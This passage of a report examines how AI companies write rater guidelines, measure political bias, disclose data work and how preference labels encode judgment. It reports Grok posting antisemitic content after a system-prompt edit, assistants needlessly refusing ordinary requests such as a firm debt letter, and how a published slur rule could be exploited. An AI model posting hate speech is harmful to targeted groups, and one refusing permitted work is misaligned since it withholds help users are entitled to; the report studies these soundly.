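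Under the instructions for Google's raters, whether offensive content counted as a safety violation depended on who had introduced it. In September 2025, the Guardian reported on a document it had seen, which the contractor GlobalLogic had sent to raters that April. According to the article, which Casilli reprinted in full, the new guidelines let the model repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material or lies without committing a safety violation, as long as it hadn't generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said the model previously couldn't use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, it could repeat a slur that the user had typed first.

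Raters of any political view can apply this rule by checking the user's message. It also allows some useful answers, such as explaining a slur that a student found in an old novel. But it would also excuse an assistant that repeated a user's insults about a colleague in a polished email, because the words came from the user in both cases, even though the email, unlike the explanation, is likely to hurt someone.

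Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed. The Guardian noted that in December 2024 the company had added exceptions to its rules on generative AI where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, for example in art or education. The newspaper thought this seemed to put the distinction between generating and repeating hate speech into Google's rules. But the published exceptions depend on the benefit of the content, while the raters' rule, as the Guardian describes it, depends only on where the content came from. A rater who saw the email would have passed it under the raters' rule and probably failed it under the published exceptions.

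### Apple's list of sensitive topics

In September 2025, Politico reported on two sets of guidelines for Apple's raters, both of which it had reviewed. About 200 raters at the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a translation and data company, judged responses from Apple's models. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the raters used the first set from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office.

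The first set classed "intolerance" as harmful and described it partly as "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". The second dropped that passage and a mention of systemic racism, but still classed discrimination as harmful. It also added diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights.

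Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said that it regularly updates its evaluation topics. Phil Shawe, Transperfect's president, also called the claims false, saying that the company had received more than 70 updates in the previous year and that none had changed any policy. 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple didn't deny the specific edits.

MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump's nonsense* (2025) attributes the edits to Trump's campaign against DEI. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* considers them routine maintenance. It argues that marking a topic as controversial only means raters should expect more care, context and evidence in the response, and that Apple has kept its own diversity programmes despite the pressure.

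The most quoted example, a user asking why Trump supporters are "so radical", appears in both versions of the guidelines and doesn't settle the argument. The old version treated the question as possible discrimination based on political affiliation. In the new version, raters are asked to scrutinise the word "radical", since applying it to a whole group can be stereotyping. The old version had therefore already treated the question as a potential harm to Trump's supporters, although MobileSyrup presents the change as closer scrutiny on their behalf.

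The change to "intolerance" probably matters more. Suppose an assistant writes an argument for ending a company's diversity programme. Under the old definition, a rater could have marked the response as harmful because it was reluctant to embrace diversity. Under the new guidelines, the rater would treat DEI as a contested subject and check whether the response handled it carefully. The rater's label might therefore change, even though Apple can truthfully say that its general principles are the same.

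None of this shows why Apple made the edits. The company may have wanted to please the president, or it may have thought its old definition treated one side of a public argument as bigotry.

### Whether any of these approaches is neutral

The instructions contain five broad approaches to political questions. They work very differently on a moral dispute and on a factual question that has become political:

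| Approach | "Should abortion be legal?" | "Do vaccines cause autism?" |
|---|---|---|
| Present several views | Sets out the main positions | Gives a discredited claim too much space |
| Take no side | Leaves the decision to the user | Withholds the correct answer |
| Follow the evidence | Supplies relevant facts, which can't settle the moral question | Answers no |
| Correct a perceived slant | Moves the answer away from the side the model is thought to favour | May weaken a correct answer that people associate with one side |
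| Mark the topic as sensitive | Makes raters check the answer closely | Makes raters check the answer closely |

No single approach handles both questions well, so a company has to decide which questions belong together before it can instruct raters. OpenAI's Model Spec does this fairly sensibly by separating matters of fact from matters of value, but somebody at OpenAI still decided that euthanasia is open to debate and slavery isn't. In 1850, many Americans using the same method would have treated slavery as an open question.

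A company affects the debate over a subject whether or not it classifies the subject as a culture-war topic. In 2022, OpenAI put homosexuality on its list of such topics and told raters to prefer an assistant that described several viewpoints. A gay user might reasonably feel that the assistant was treating their marriage as open to debate. If OpenAI had taken homosexuality off the list, a religious conservative could have complained that the company had declared the debate over. OpenAI concedes that its approach may be controversial because the assistant can stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong.

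The Spec's advice on balancing several views has a similar problem. The assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but these can conflict. If 60% of the public believes something that hardly any specialist accepts, a rater could defend a response that gives the belief most of the space or one that gives it a single sentence. Acceptance also varies by place. For example, views on gun ownership that are common in Texas are rare in Japan.

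Snoswell concludes that no AI is unbiased and that companies differ mainly in how openly they show their values. Snoswell considers Musk more honest than competitors in one way, because his public statements make Grok's behaviour easy to trace, but more deceptive in another, because he claims to be objective. The point about openness is good, but the conclusion goes too far if it suggests that all instructions are equally partisan. An assistant that will write a campaign speech for either party is less partisan than one that will write it only for the Democrats, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

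One way to test whether an instruction is even-handed is to swap the sides. A company could take its instruction about "radical" Trump supporters, replace them with supporters of a left-wing politician, and ask whether raters should reach the same verdict. Apple's reasoning about stereotypes passes because it would apply to any group. An instruction to look for "woke ideology" fails unless raters are also told to look for its right-wing equivalents. The test is less useful for questions of fact, since a fair answer about vaccines shouldn't treat both sides alike.

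Even a company that passed this test wouldn't satisfy everybody, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* says universal approval is unlikely however OpenAI trains its models. People who think an issue is settled tend to see balance as cowardice, and those who disagree with a clear answer tend to see it as bias.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has since made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Under *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for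 them or can readily see them. The order doesn't directly regulate the assistants that companies offer to the public.

The order gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma. A supporter of DEI would say that this example violates the order's own principle of neutrality. The order's defenders can point out that the principle, as written, also covers dogmas of the right, but agencies have been given a named example from only one side. xAI's instructions to raters had the same weakness.

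One of the order's complaints is about a model's answer that a user should not misgender a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes almost the same question, and the compliant answer is that misgendering would be acceptable. People who disagree strongly about gender could accept that answer, since hardly anyone thinks good manners matter more than preventing a nuclear war.

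In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on the order that told agencies to obtain basic documents from sellers, such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a summary of a model's abilities and limits). Agencies must also make sure users can report answers that break the principles. The documents may help an agency see what a company intended, but the agency would learn more from rater guidelines about how the company turned those intentions into labels.

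The order can't explain the instructions that journalists uncovered, because they all predate it. Apple issued its new guidelines in March 2025, and GlobalLogic sent its document in April. If political pressure influenced the instructions, it came from the election or from Trump's earlier actions against DEI.

### How companies measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after the order. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), worded from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. A model then graded ChatGPT's responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

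OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors'. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If 1% of responses concerned politics, as many as one in a hundred of those could show bias.

The test found the most bias in answers to strongly worded liberal questions. In a post from the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, a critic asks how anyone could identify objective statements about "culture and identity", one of the topic areas. The critic thinks the exercise requires a belief in absolute truth on every subject. This seems too harsh, because a grader can often tell that a response has dismissed the user's view without knowing who is right about abortion.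 But the objection applies to one-sided coverage, because the grader has to decide which perspectives a response should include before marking it down for leaving one out.

Anthropic avoided some of this difficulty by comparing pairs of answers. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), it used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposite political positions. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. This is a version of swapping the sides. The shares of pairs that it judged even-handed were:

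| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The test can also reward a model for arguing equally well for a sound position and an unsound one, so it measures evenhandedness better than it measures accuracy. Each company used one of its own models as the main grader in its test. If the grader and the model being tested had learned the same idea of a balanced answer, the grader would not detect what the model's answers left out.

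All of these models are now old, and a score for one says little about its successors.

### Whether the instructions changed the models

A change in rater guidelines affects an assistant only if raters follow it, the company uses their labels in training, and the labels are strong enough to alter what the model learned earlier. There is little public evidence on any of these steps for the instructions that journalists obtained.

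The fossil fuel example shows how hard it is to connect an instruction with behaviour. OpenAI told raters that the assistant should write the essay, yet users complained that ChatGPT wouldn't. We can't tell from the published date whether the instruction dates from July 2022 or was added that December. If it dates from July, it had failed to produce the intended behaviour by launch, but if OpenAI added it in December, it may have been responding to the complaints.

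Companies also dispute that raters' verdicts are used in training. Google told the Guardian that ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Apple described its vendors' work as evaluation. Guidelines for evaluation can still matter, because a company may use the scores to help decide which version of a model to release. A looser rule on repeated slurs would then let through a version that would have failed the year before.

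Grok seems to be the clearest case of instructions changing a model's politics, but the best-documented change came from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, and did not involve raters. In July 2025, xAI edited this prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes how users noticed a shift in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Czopek thinks both Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. xAI apologised and took steps to stop the hate speech.

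People disagree about whether xAI's earlier training had moved Grok to the right. *Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Grok's politics as an alignment failure, because xAI had been unable to overcome what the model learned from the internet. A commenter replied that it would be trivially easy to give a model Republican opinions, so xAI probably hadn't tried. In the commenter's view, Musk assumed that other companies had trained their models to be "woke" and that leaving out such training would be enough. Grok 4's high score on Anthropic's test is not evidence for either view, because the instructions to raters could have corrected a lean to the left or had almost no effect.

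There is somewhat better evidence about how closely models follow published rules in general. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between developers. The statements covered much more than politics, but the result is still a reason not to treat a sentence in the Model Spec or a rater's manual as a description of what an assistant does.

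Political instructions could matter even if they affect few labels, since a tiny share of safety comparisons was enough to cause the needless refusals in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards. To find out how much a new political instruction matters, a company could have raters label the same responses under the old and new guidelines, train a copy of the model on each set of labels, and ask both copies the same questions. The reports on xAI, Apple and Google describe no such experiment.

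## Who the raters are and what companies disclose

Two raters can follow the same rule about insulting jokes and still disagree about whether a joke is insulting, so the labels depend partly on who the raters are. Much of the public information about raters' backgrounds comes from three papers published in 2022.

### Three sets of figures from 2022

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 answered. Anthropic surveyed its red-team workers, whose choices trained its harmlessness reward model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 115 of the 324 workers answered. For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues published figures on 116 people who judged whether responses were safe.

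| | InstructGPT raters | Anthropic's red-team workers | LaMDA's safety raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the figures | 19 of about 40 | 115 of 324 | 116 |
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, seven other nationalities | All in the US | All in the US |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Men | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 41% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 27% |
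| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 15% |
| Asian | About 58% | 3% | About 12% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 45% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 77% |

OpenAI's respondents were mostly young and from outside the United States, while Anthropic's were mostly white Americans over 35. Ganguli and colleagues noted that white people were slightly over-represented among Anthropic's workers and that the workers were about twice as likely to have degrees as the US population. They did not discuss a larger gap in their table, which lists only one Hispanic person among the 115 respondents, although nearly a fifth of the country is Hispanic. OpenAI's and Google's surveys let people give more than one ethnicity.

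Some of the percentages describe very few people. OpenAI's nationality figures are consistent with 18 answers, so "17% American" means three Americans. Its table lists 10 people as Southeast Asian, but the only Southeast Asian nationality listed is Filipino, with four respondents. The four Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest option, since the table has no row for South Asians.

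Google had a separate group, including some of its own employees, hold the conversations that LaMDA's safety raters judged. This group was 60% male, 56% were aged 25 to 34, and 44% had a graduate degree. For some conversations, Google told them to pick a sensitive topic and decide for themselves what counted as sensitive. Subjects that rarely trouble well-educated people in their late twenties, such as being refused a pension, may therefore have come up less often, however varied the safety raters were.

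OpenAI said legal constraints prevented it from hiring contractors by demographic criteria. If other employers face the same limit, a company that wants raters to represent the public may have to recruit them as study participants, as Anthropic did for Collective Constitutional AI.

### Why the surveys don't describe the labels

None of the three tables covers religion or political views, which could affect how a rater judges an essay on abortion or a joke about gay people. OpenAI's table also leaves out disability and sexual orientation, which the other two include. Companies may be reluctant to ask workers about their beliefs, but it is possible. *STAR* (2024), a study in which people in the United States tried to provoke harmful responses and labelled the results, includes a table of the participants' religions.

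A larger problem is that the tables give numbers of people, while a reward model learns from the labels those people produce. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of their workers had made roughly 80% of the attacks. Suppose all 324 workers had answered the survey and exactly half were women. If the 50 busiest workers were all men, women would have made at most about 20% of the attacks. If those 50 were all women, the figure would be at least about 80%, but the survey results would be the same.

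Nonresponse adds more uncertainty. Sixty women answered Anthropic's survey and 209 workers did not answer, so women could have made up anywhere from 19% to 83% of the whole group. The true figure is probably far from both extremes. But people who rely on the work for most of their income may differ from those who do it occasionally in how many labels they produce and how willing they are to fill in an unpaid form.

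Google's figures have a similar gap, because the LaMDA paper doesn't show how evenly the raters shared the work. Three people judged each of 48,348 responses, which averages about 1,250 judgments per rater if the 116 people did all of them.

Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks, because they had collected the survey anonymously. There was good reason for such protection. Google promised the people who provoked LaMDA that nobody would link their words to them personally, and without that promise some might have avoided the worst subjects. A company could still ask raters for permission to link their survey answers to their work internally, then publish only totals, such as the share of comparisons made by people over 50. These totals would be more useful than another table of respondents, because raters' backgrounds predict some of their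 safety judgments.

### What companies disclose now

The most systematic evidence on current disclosure comes from an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. Twelve of the questions concern how a company acquired its training data, and four concern its rules for the model's behaviour:

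| Company | Behaviour rules | Acquiring training data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% |
| Google | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% |

Only three of the twelve data questions directly concern people who create or label data. They cover which sources supplied the most human-made data, what instructions those sources received, and how the workers were paid, where they lived and what protections they had. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report* show that both companies scored zero on all three. OpenAI's only point for data acquisition was for explaining how websites can block its crawler. Google got four points, one for its crawler, one for telling users how it uses their data, and two for answers about data written by models, so its higher score doesn't mean it was more open about raters.

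A company could earn the point for the question about workers just by admitting that it didn't know how its suppliers treated them.

The companies' own documents mention raters only briefly. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model says that some training data came from "human trainers". Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 lists "human preference" data. Neither phrase specifies how many people took part or what the company asked them to do.

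The companies have since replaced the models in the index, but at least one later release followed the same pattern. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did disclose some details, including the broad types of data it used and its use of a constitution, the company's written statement of Claude's values.

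Outsiders can therefore read a good deal about how companies want their assistants to behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, Anthropic publishes its constitution, and Google lists the kinds of content that Gemini's safety policies forbid, including harassment and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. But a reader can't tell from a policy against harassment whether Google's raters should count the firm demand to the flatmate as harassment. That would belong in the rater guidelines, which neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed for the models in the index.

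*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most or all developers were opaque about data labour in the index's first two editions. The average score across all topics then fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the questions became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit information, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among those that didn't, so the researchers scored it on the public information they could find.

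### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official template sorts the data by origin, such as public datasets, web crawling and users, but has no section for the instructions given to raters. Researchers who developed a way to assess these summaries describe significant shortcomings in the template in *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press), but still consider it the best available chance to see what goes into the leading models.

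The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which covers training methods and what a model is designed to optimise. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 index, but Wan and colleagues attribute this mostly to openness about topics such as usage policies.

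California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to summarise their training data, including the types of labels in it. A company could presumably meet the label requirement by writing "human preference comparisons", without describing the people who made them. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to publish rater guidelines.

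These laws mainly help people find out whether a company used their copyrighted work or prepared for a disaster. They are of little use to someone wondering why an assistant refuses to write a firm letter about a debt.

### What workers and reporters add

Some of the missing information comes from raters themselves. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

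Two of the findings are directly relevant to the quality of labels. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

The time a rater has could change a moral judgment. A rater with ten minutes to compare the refusal with the firm demand can check whether the guidelines treat a payment deadline as a threat, while a rater with one minute may see the deadline, assume it is a threat and choose the refusal. If many raters do this, the reward model learns from their hasty choices in the same way it would from considered ones.

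Payment by the task can have a similar effect. Anthropic's red-team workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. A worker who rushed through three sets in an hour would have earned 50% more than one who finished two.

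The union has a stake in these findings because it wants to organise data workers and is asking policymakers to protect their right to bargain. People with complaints may also have been more willing to answer. The workers do various jobs, including rating search results, so the figures aren't specific to people who compare chatbot responses.

OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters was much more positive. Of the 19 who answered, 17 agreed that they were paid fairly, 18 found the work enjoyable, and all 19 said the instructions made their task clear. That survey has the opposite weakness, because the employer ran it. Both results could still be accurate, because OpenAI's raters worked in a small team that could put questions to the researchers, while many of the workers in the union's survey work for the big technology companies through layers of contractors.

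The contractors also make it harder to find out who the raters are. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, says AI developers rarely disclose whether they do this work in-house or through intermediaries.

Reporters have uncovered rater instructions that affect what a label means. In December 2024, TechCrunch found that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had changed its rules for people rating Gemini's responses. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), raters were previously supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rules, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note what knowledge they lacked.

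Google replied that raters also judge style and format. This is reasonable, because a person doesn't need medical training to notice that an answer about a drug is rude or confusing. But the same person could give high marks to a clear, polite answer that recommends a fatal dose. This matters little if Google ignores the rater's view of the medical content, but if it combines everything into one score, a dangerous answer could score well because it is polite.

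### Whether companies should publish their guidelines

Google's main reason for keeping these details private is security. It told the index's researchers that detailed information about training data gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating it. This concern is real for supplier names, since someone who knew which firm labels Gemini's responses could apply for a job there and mark dangerous answers as safe. But some suppliers' names are already public, and the argument is much weaker for raters' pay or the countries they live in.

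Published guidelines could also help people misuse an assistant. A user who read that raters accept a slur if the user typed it first would know how to get the assistant to repeat one. Determined users can find many such gaps by trial and error, but the guidelines would save them time. A company could reduce this risk by publishing its rules and most of its examples while withholding its gold labels and the most easily exploited cases.

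Companies have been less cautious in the past. Google published LaMDA's safety objectives in 2022, along with pictures of the questions its raters answered, and OpenAI released part of its guidelines for ChatGPT in 2023. Wan and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic cite security as a reason for not answering some questions, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn a point. This is some evidence that a company can describe a sensitive practice in general terms without making the practice useless.

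Google offers general principles instead of details. It says it helped develop guidelines for responsible data work, under which companies pay workers above the local living wage and give them verified instructions. Google received no points for this in the index because the principles don't show what happened to the people who worked on Gemini 2.5. Readers can't check whether pay exceeded the local living wage without knowing what workers were paid and where they worked.

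Commercial reasons probably matter too. A long manual takes years of corrections to write, and a competitor could quickly copy a published one. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also stay quiet about training data because of copyright lawsuits, but this does little to explain their silence about raters, because the companies or their contractors wrote the raters' instructions.

The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to other businesses. This suggests that such companies can be transparent in the way the index asks, although one company declined to take part because it said this didn't suit a business of that kind. Stanford University (2025) concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. This seems mostly right, but the choice is probably easier for IBM, because far fewer people try to trick its models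 than try to trick ChatGPT, and its models' answers about abortion seldom make the news.

The best argument for publishing raters' manuals is that outsiders could compare them with the public rules they are supposed to put into practice. If a company's public rules allow a firm demand for payment but its manual classifies any pressure on a debtor as harmful, a reader could see the conflict and report it. At present, the reader sees only that the assistant refuses to write the demand, and can't tell whether the refusal came from the manual, from hurried raters or from some other part of training.

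Publication could also make manuals less informative. A company that expects every example to appear in a newspaper may write vaguer rules and answer the difficult questions in meetings. This is a serious objection, because OpenAI already settled some questions for its raters in weekly meetings and a private chat room. But a vague manual would also hurt the company, since thousands of raters working through contractors need written answers to apply the same standard.

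Secrecy doesn't keep controversial examples out of the news. Many data workers sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public tends to see whichever pages someone leaks. When Apple denied that its policy had shifted after Donald Trump's return to office, it could have supported the denial by publishing both versions of its guidelines.

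## Whose judgment the finished labels contain

Outsiders can't read most raters' manuals, but several research teams have studied the labels in public datasets. Their results help show whether a finished label reflects a company's policy, a rater's own sense of harm, or neither.

### What each answer predicts

| If labels carry | Match with gold labels | When the policy changes | When the same rater judges again | Between raters |
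|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | High | Labels change with it | Same answer | Same answer |
| Raters' moral intuitions | High only where raters happen to agree with the company | Labels stay the same | Same answer | Stable differences |
| Neither | Close to chance | Labels change at random | Answer often changes | Differences without a pattern |

Labels could also depend on surface features such as length or tone. In that case, rewording a response without changing its meaning would change its label.

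A change of policy is the most informative test, because a rater who has never read the policy can still match many gold labels. Suppose a company reverses the rule that decides 100 pairs and asks the same raters to judge them again. Let p be the share of answers that follow the policy and n the share that are guesses, while the rest follow the rater's own fixed view. A guess between two responses changes half the time, so:

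share that changes under the new rule = p + n/2

share that changes when raters simply repeat the task = n/2

If 60 of the 100 answers change under the new rule and 10 change on a plain repeat, then about 50% of answers follow the policy, 20% are guesses and 30% follow raters' own views. Real raters won't divide this neatly, but without the repeat, the company would count some guesses as answers that follow the policy.

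None of the main audits changes a policy and asks people to label again, but they do test the other predictions.

### Whether the labels follow a common standard

Anthropic largely left harm undefined, so there are no official answers to check its harmlessness comparisons against. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) instead used the 21 statements that had started the public vote for Collective Constitutional AI. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair followed each statement better, or whether neither did. They tested 2,354 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset with severity levels.

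In 15–20% of pairs, at least one principle favoured one response and at least one favoured the other. The flatmate request could produce such a conflict, since "be helpful" favours C, the firm demand, and "avoid harm" may favour B, the refusal with a lecture. The rater then has to decide which principle matters more. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that raters who repeatedly favour helpfulness over a competing principle give helpfulness a higher priority in practice, even if the official list doesn't rank the principles.

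When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters tended to favor principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, though they didn't favor any principle every time. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect, since they were asked which response was more harmful.

When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, Anthropic's raters still preferred the other response 28.9% of the time. For overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4%. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Anthropic's raters had never seen these principles, and a single principle counts as a consensus if the other 20 favour neither response. If GPT-4o found only that one response was more helpful, a rater who judged the other less harmful would count as arbitrary, despite having answered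 the question correctly. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because it had also judged which response each principle favoured.

The gap between the two datasets is some evidence that written standards affect labels, since the PKU-SafeRLHF raters had 19 categories of harm to work from. But those raters had also seen GPT-4's suggested labels, so part of their agreement with GPT-4o may come from the similarity between the two OpenAI models.

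### What a reward model learned from the labels

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's labels affected a reward model. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had released one reward model trained without Anthropic's comparisons and one trained with them. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark the conversations for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone, then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the two models' scores.

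In the earlier model, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one that was otherwise the same. In the later model it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Labels that were mostly noise would not have had this effect, so the raters must have shared a fairly strong preference for harmless text.

Even so, in 26% of pairs the later model gave the higher score to the response the rater had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with the rater, compared with 86% of the pairs where both agreed. When the models disagreed with them, the raters may have made mistakes or seen something the models missed. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness that would favour one response.

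A bigger reward model doesn't seem to help much. Buyl and colleagues trained one with about 18 times as many parameters as OpenAssistant's. It matched raters on 75.3% of harmlessness pairs, while OpenAssistant's matched them on 74% of pairs in the whole dataset. The two tests used different pairs, but the similar results suggest that the labels limit how much any model can learn from them.

Revel and colleagues also tested whether surface features mattered by having a small model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell by three percentage points, and only changes in how positive the text sounded had a clear effect. Tone therefore had some influence, but not enough to explain most of the scores. The test measured only the reward model's sensitivity to tone, and the raters' sensitivity might have been higher or lower.

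The study has two other weaknesses. It treats the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as one set, although raters answered a different question for each. It also depends on GPT-4 Turbo's descriptions of the text, and some of those descriptions changed when the researchers used another model.

### How the setting changes what people prefer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven public datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They converted the difference between the two responses in each pair into a list of numbers, then trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to represent that difference with 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words from examples. The researchers then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning,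 after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Deflects or expresses uncertainty | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
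| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets built from conversations about values.

Anthropic's raters would probably have marked down response A, the blackmail note, but an LMArena visitor who wanted the note might well have preferred it to a refusal. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the labels in PRISM and another dataset, MultiPref, favoured less harmful responses, while votes from a chatbot arena hardly did.

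The same person could vote against refusals on LMArena and reject the blackmail note as a rater for Anthropic, so these results don't show that the two groups have different morals. LMArena's visitors judge answers to their own requests, and few people enjoy being refused. Anthropic's raters had to pick out the more harmful response.

The labels also depend on who supplies the responses, because raters can't favor a value that none of the responses reflects. PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start conversations about values. PRISM used responses from 21 models, and these responses differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, so its raters could choose, for example, between answers that did and didn't discuss the environment.

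Movva and colleagues checked their features against reasons that Community Alignment's raters wrote. At least one of a pair's active features matched the rater's reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random features. But the features explain only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict, and their correlation with raters' choices doesn't show what caused those choices. For example, answers about sustainability may have lost because they were preachy or ignored the user's budget, not because raters disliked protecting the environment.

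The researchers also relabelled LMArena examples in which visitors had voted against refusals. This improved results on a safety test by 37% without reducing general performance. The repair is sensible, but the new labels reflect the researchers' view of what the visitors should have preferred rather than what they did prefer, and someone who later downloaded the dataset might not realize this.

### Whether raters differ in stable ways

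Anthropic's public data can't show whether one rater was consistently stricter than another. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the data has no stable identifiers for the people who produced it.

The DICES dataset is much better for this purpose. It contains 350 conversations, each judged by 123 raters, along with gold labels from safety experts. Oesterling and colleagues used it to test their method of imitating each rater with a simple model. For each rater, they looked for rules of the form "unsafe if the user does this and the assistant does that", then compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

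Some raters misread the task and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written, when they were supposed to judge the assistant's response. Others objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts accepted these responses, but the instructions didn't clearly settle either case.

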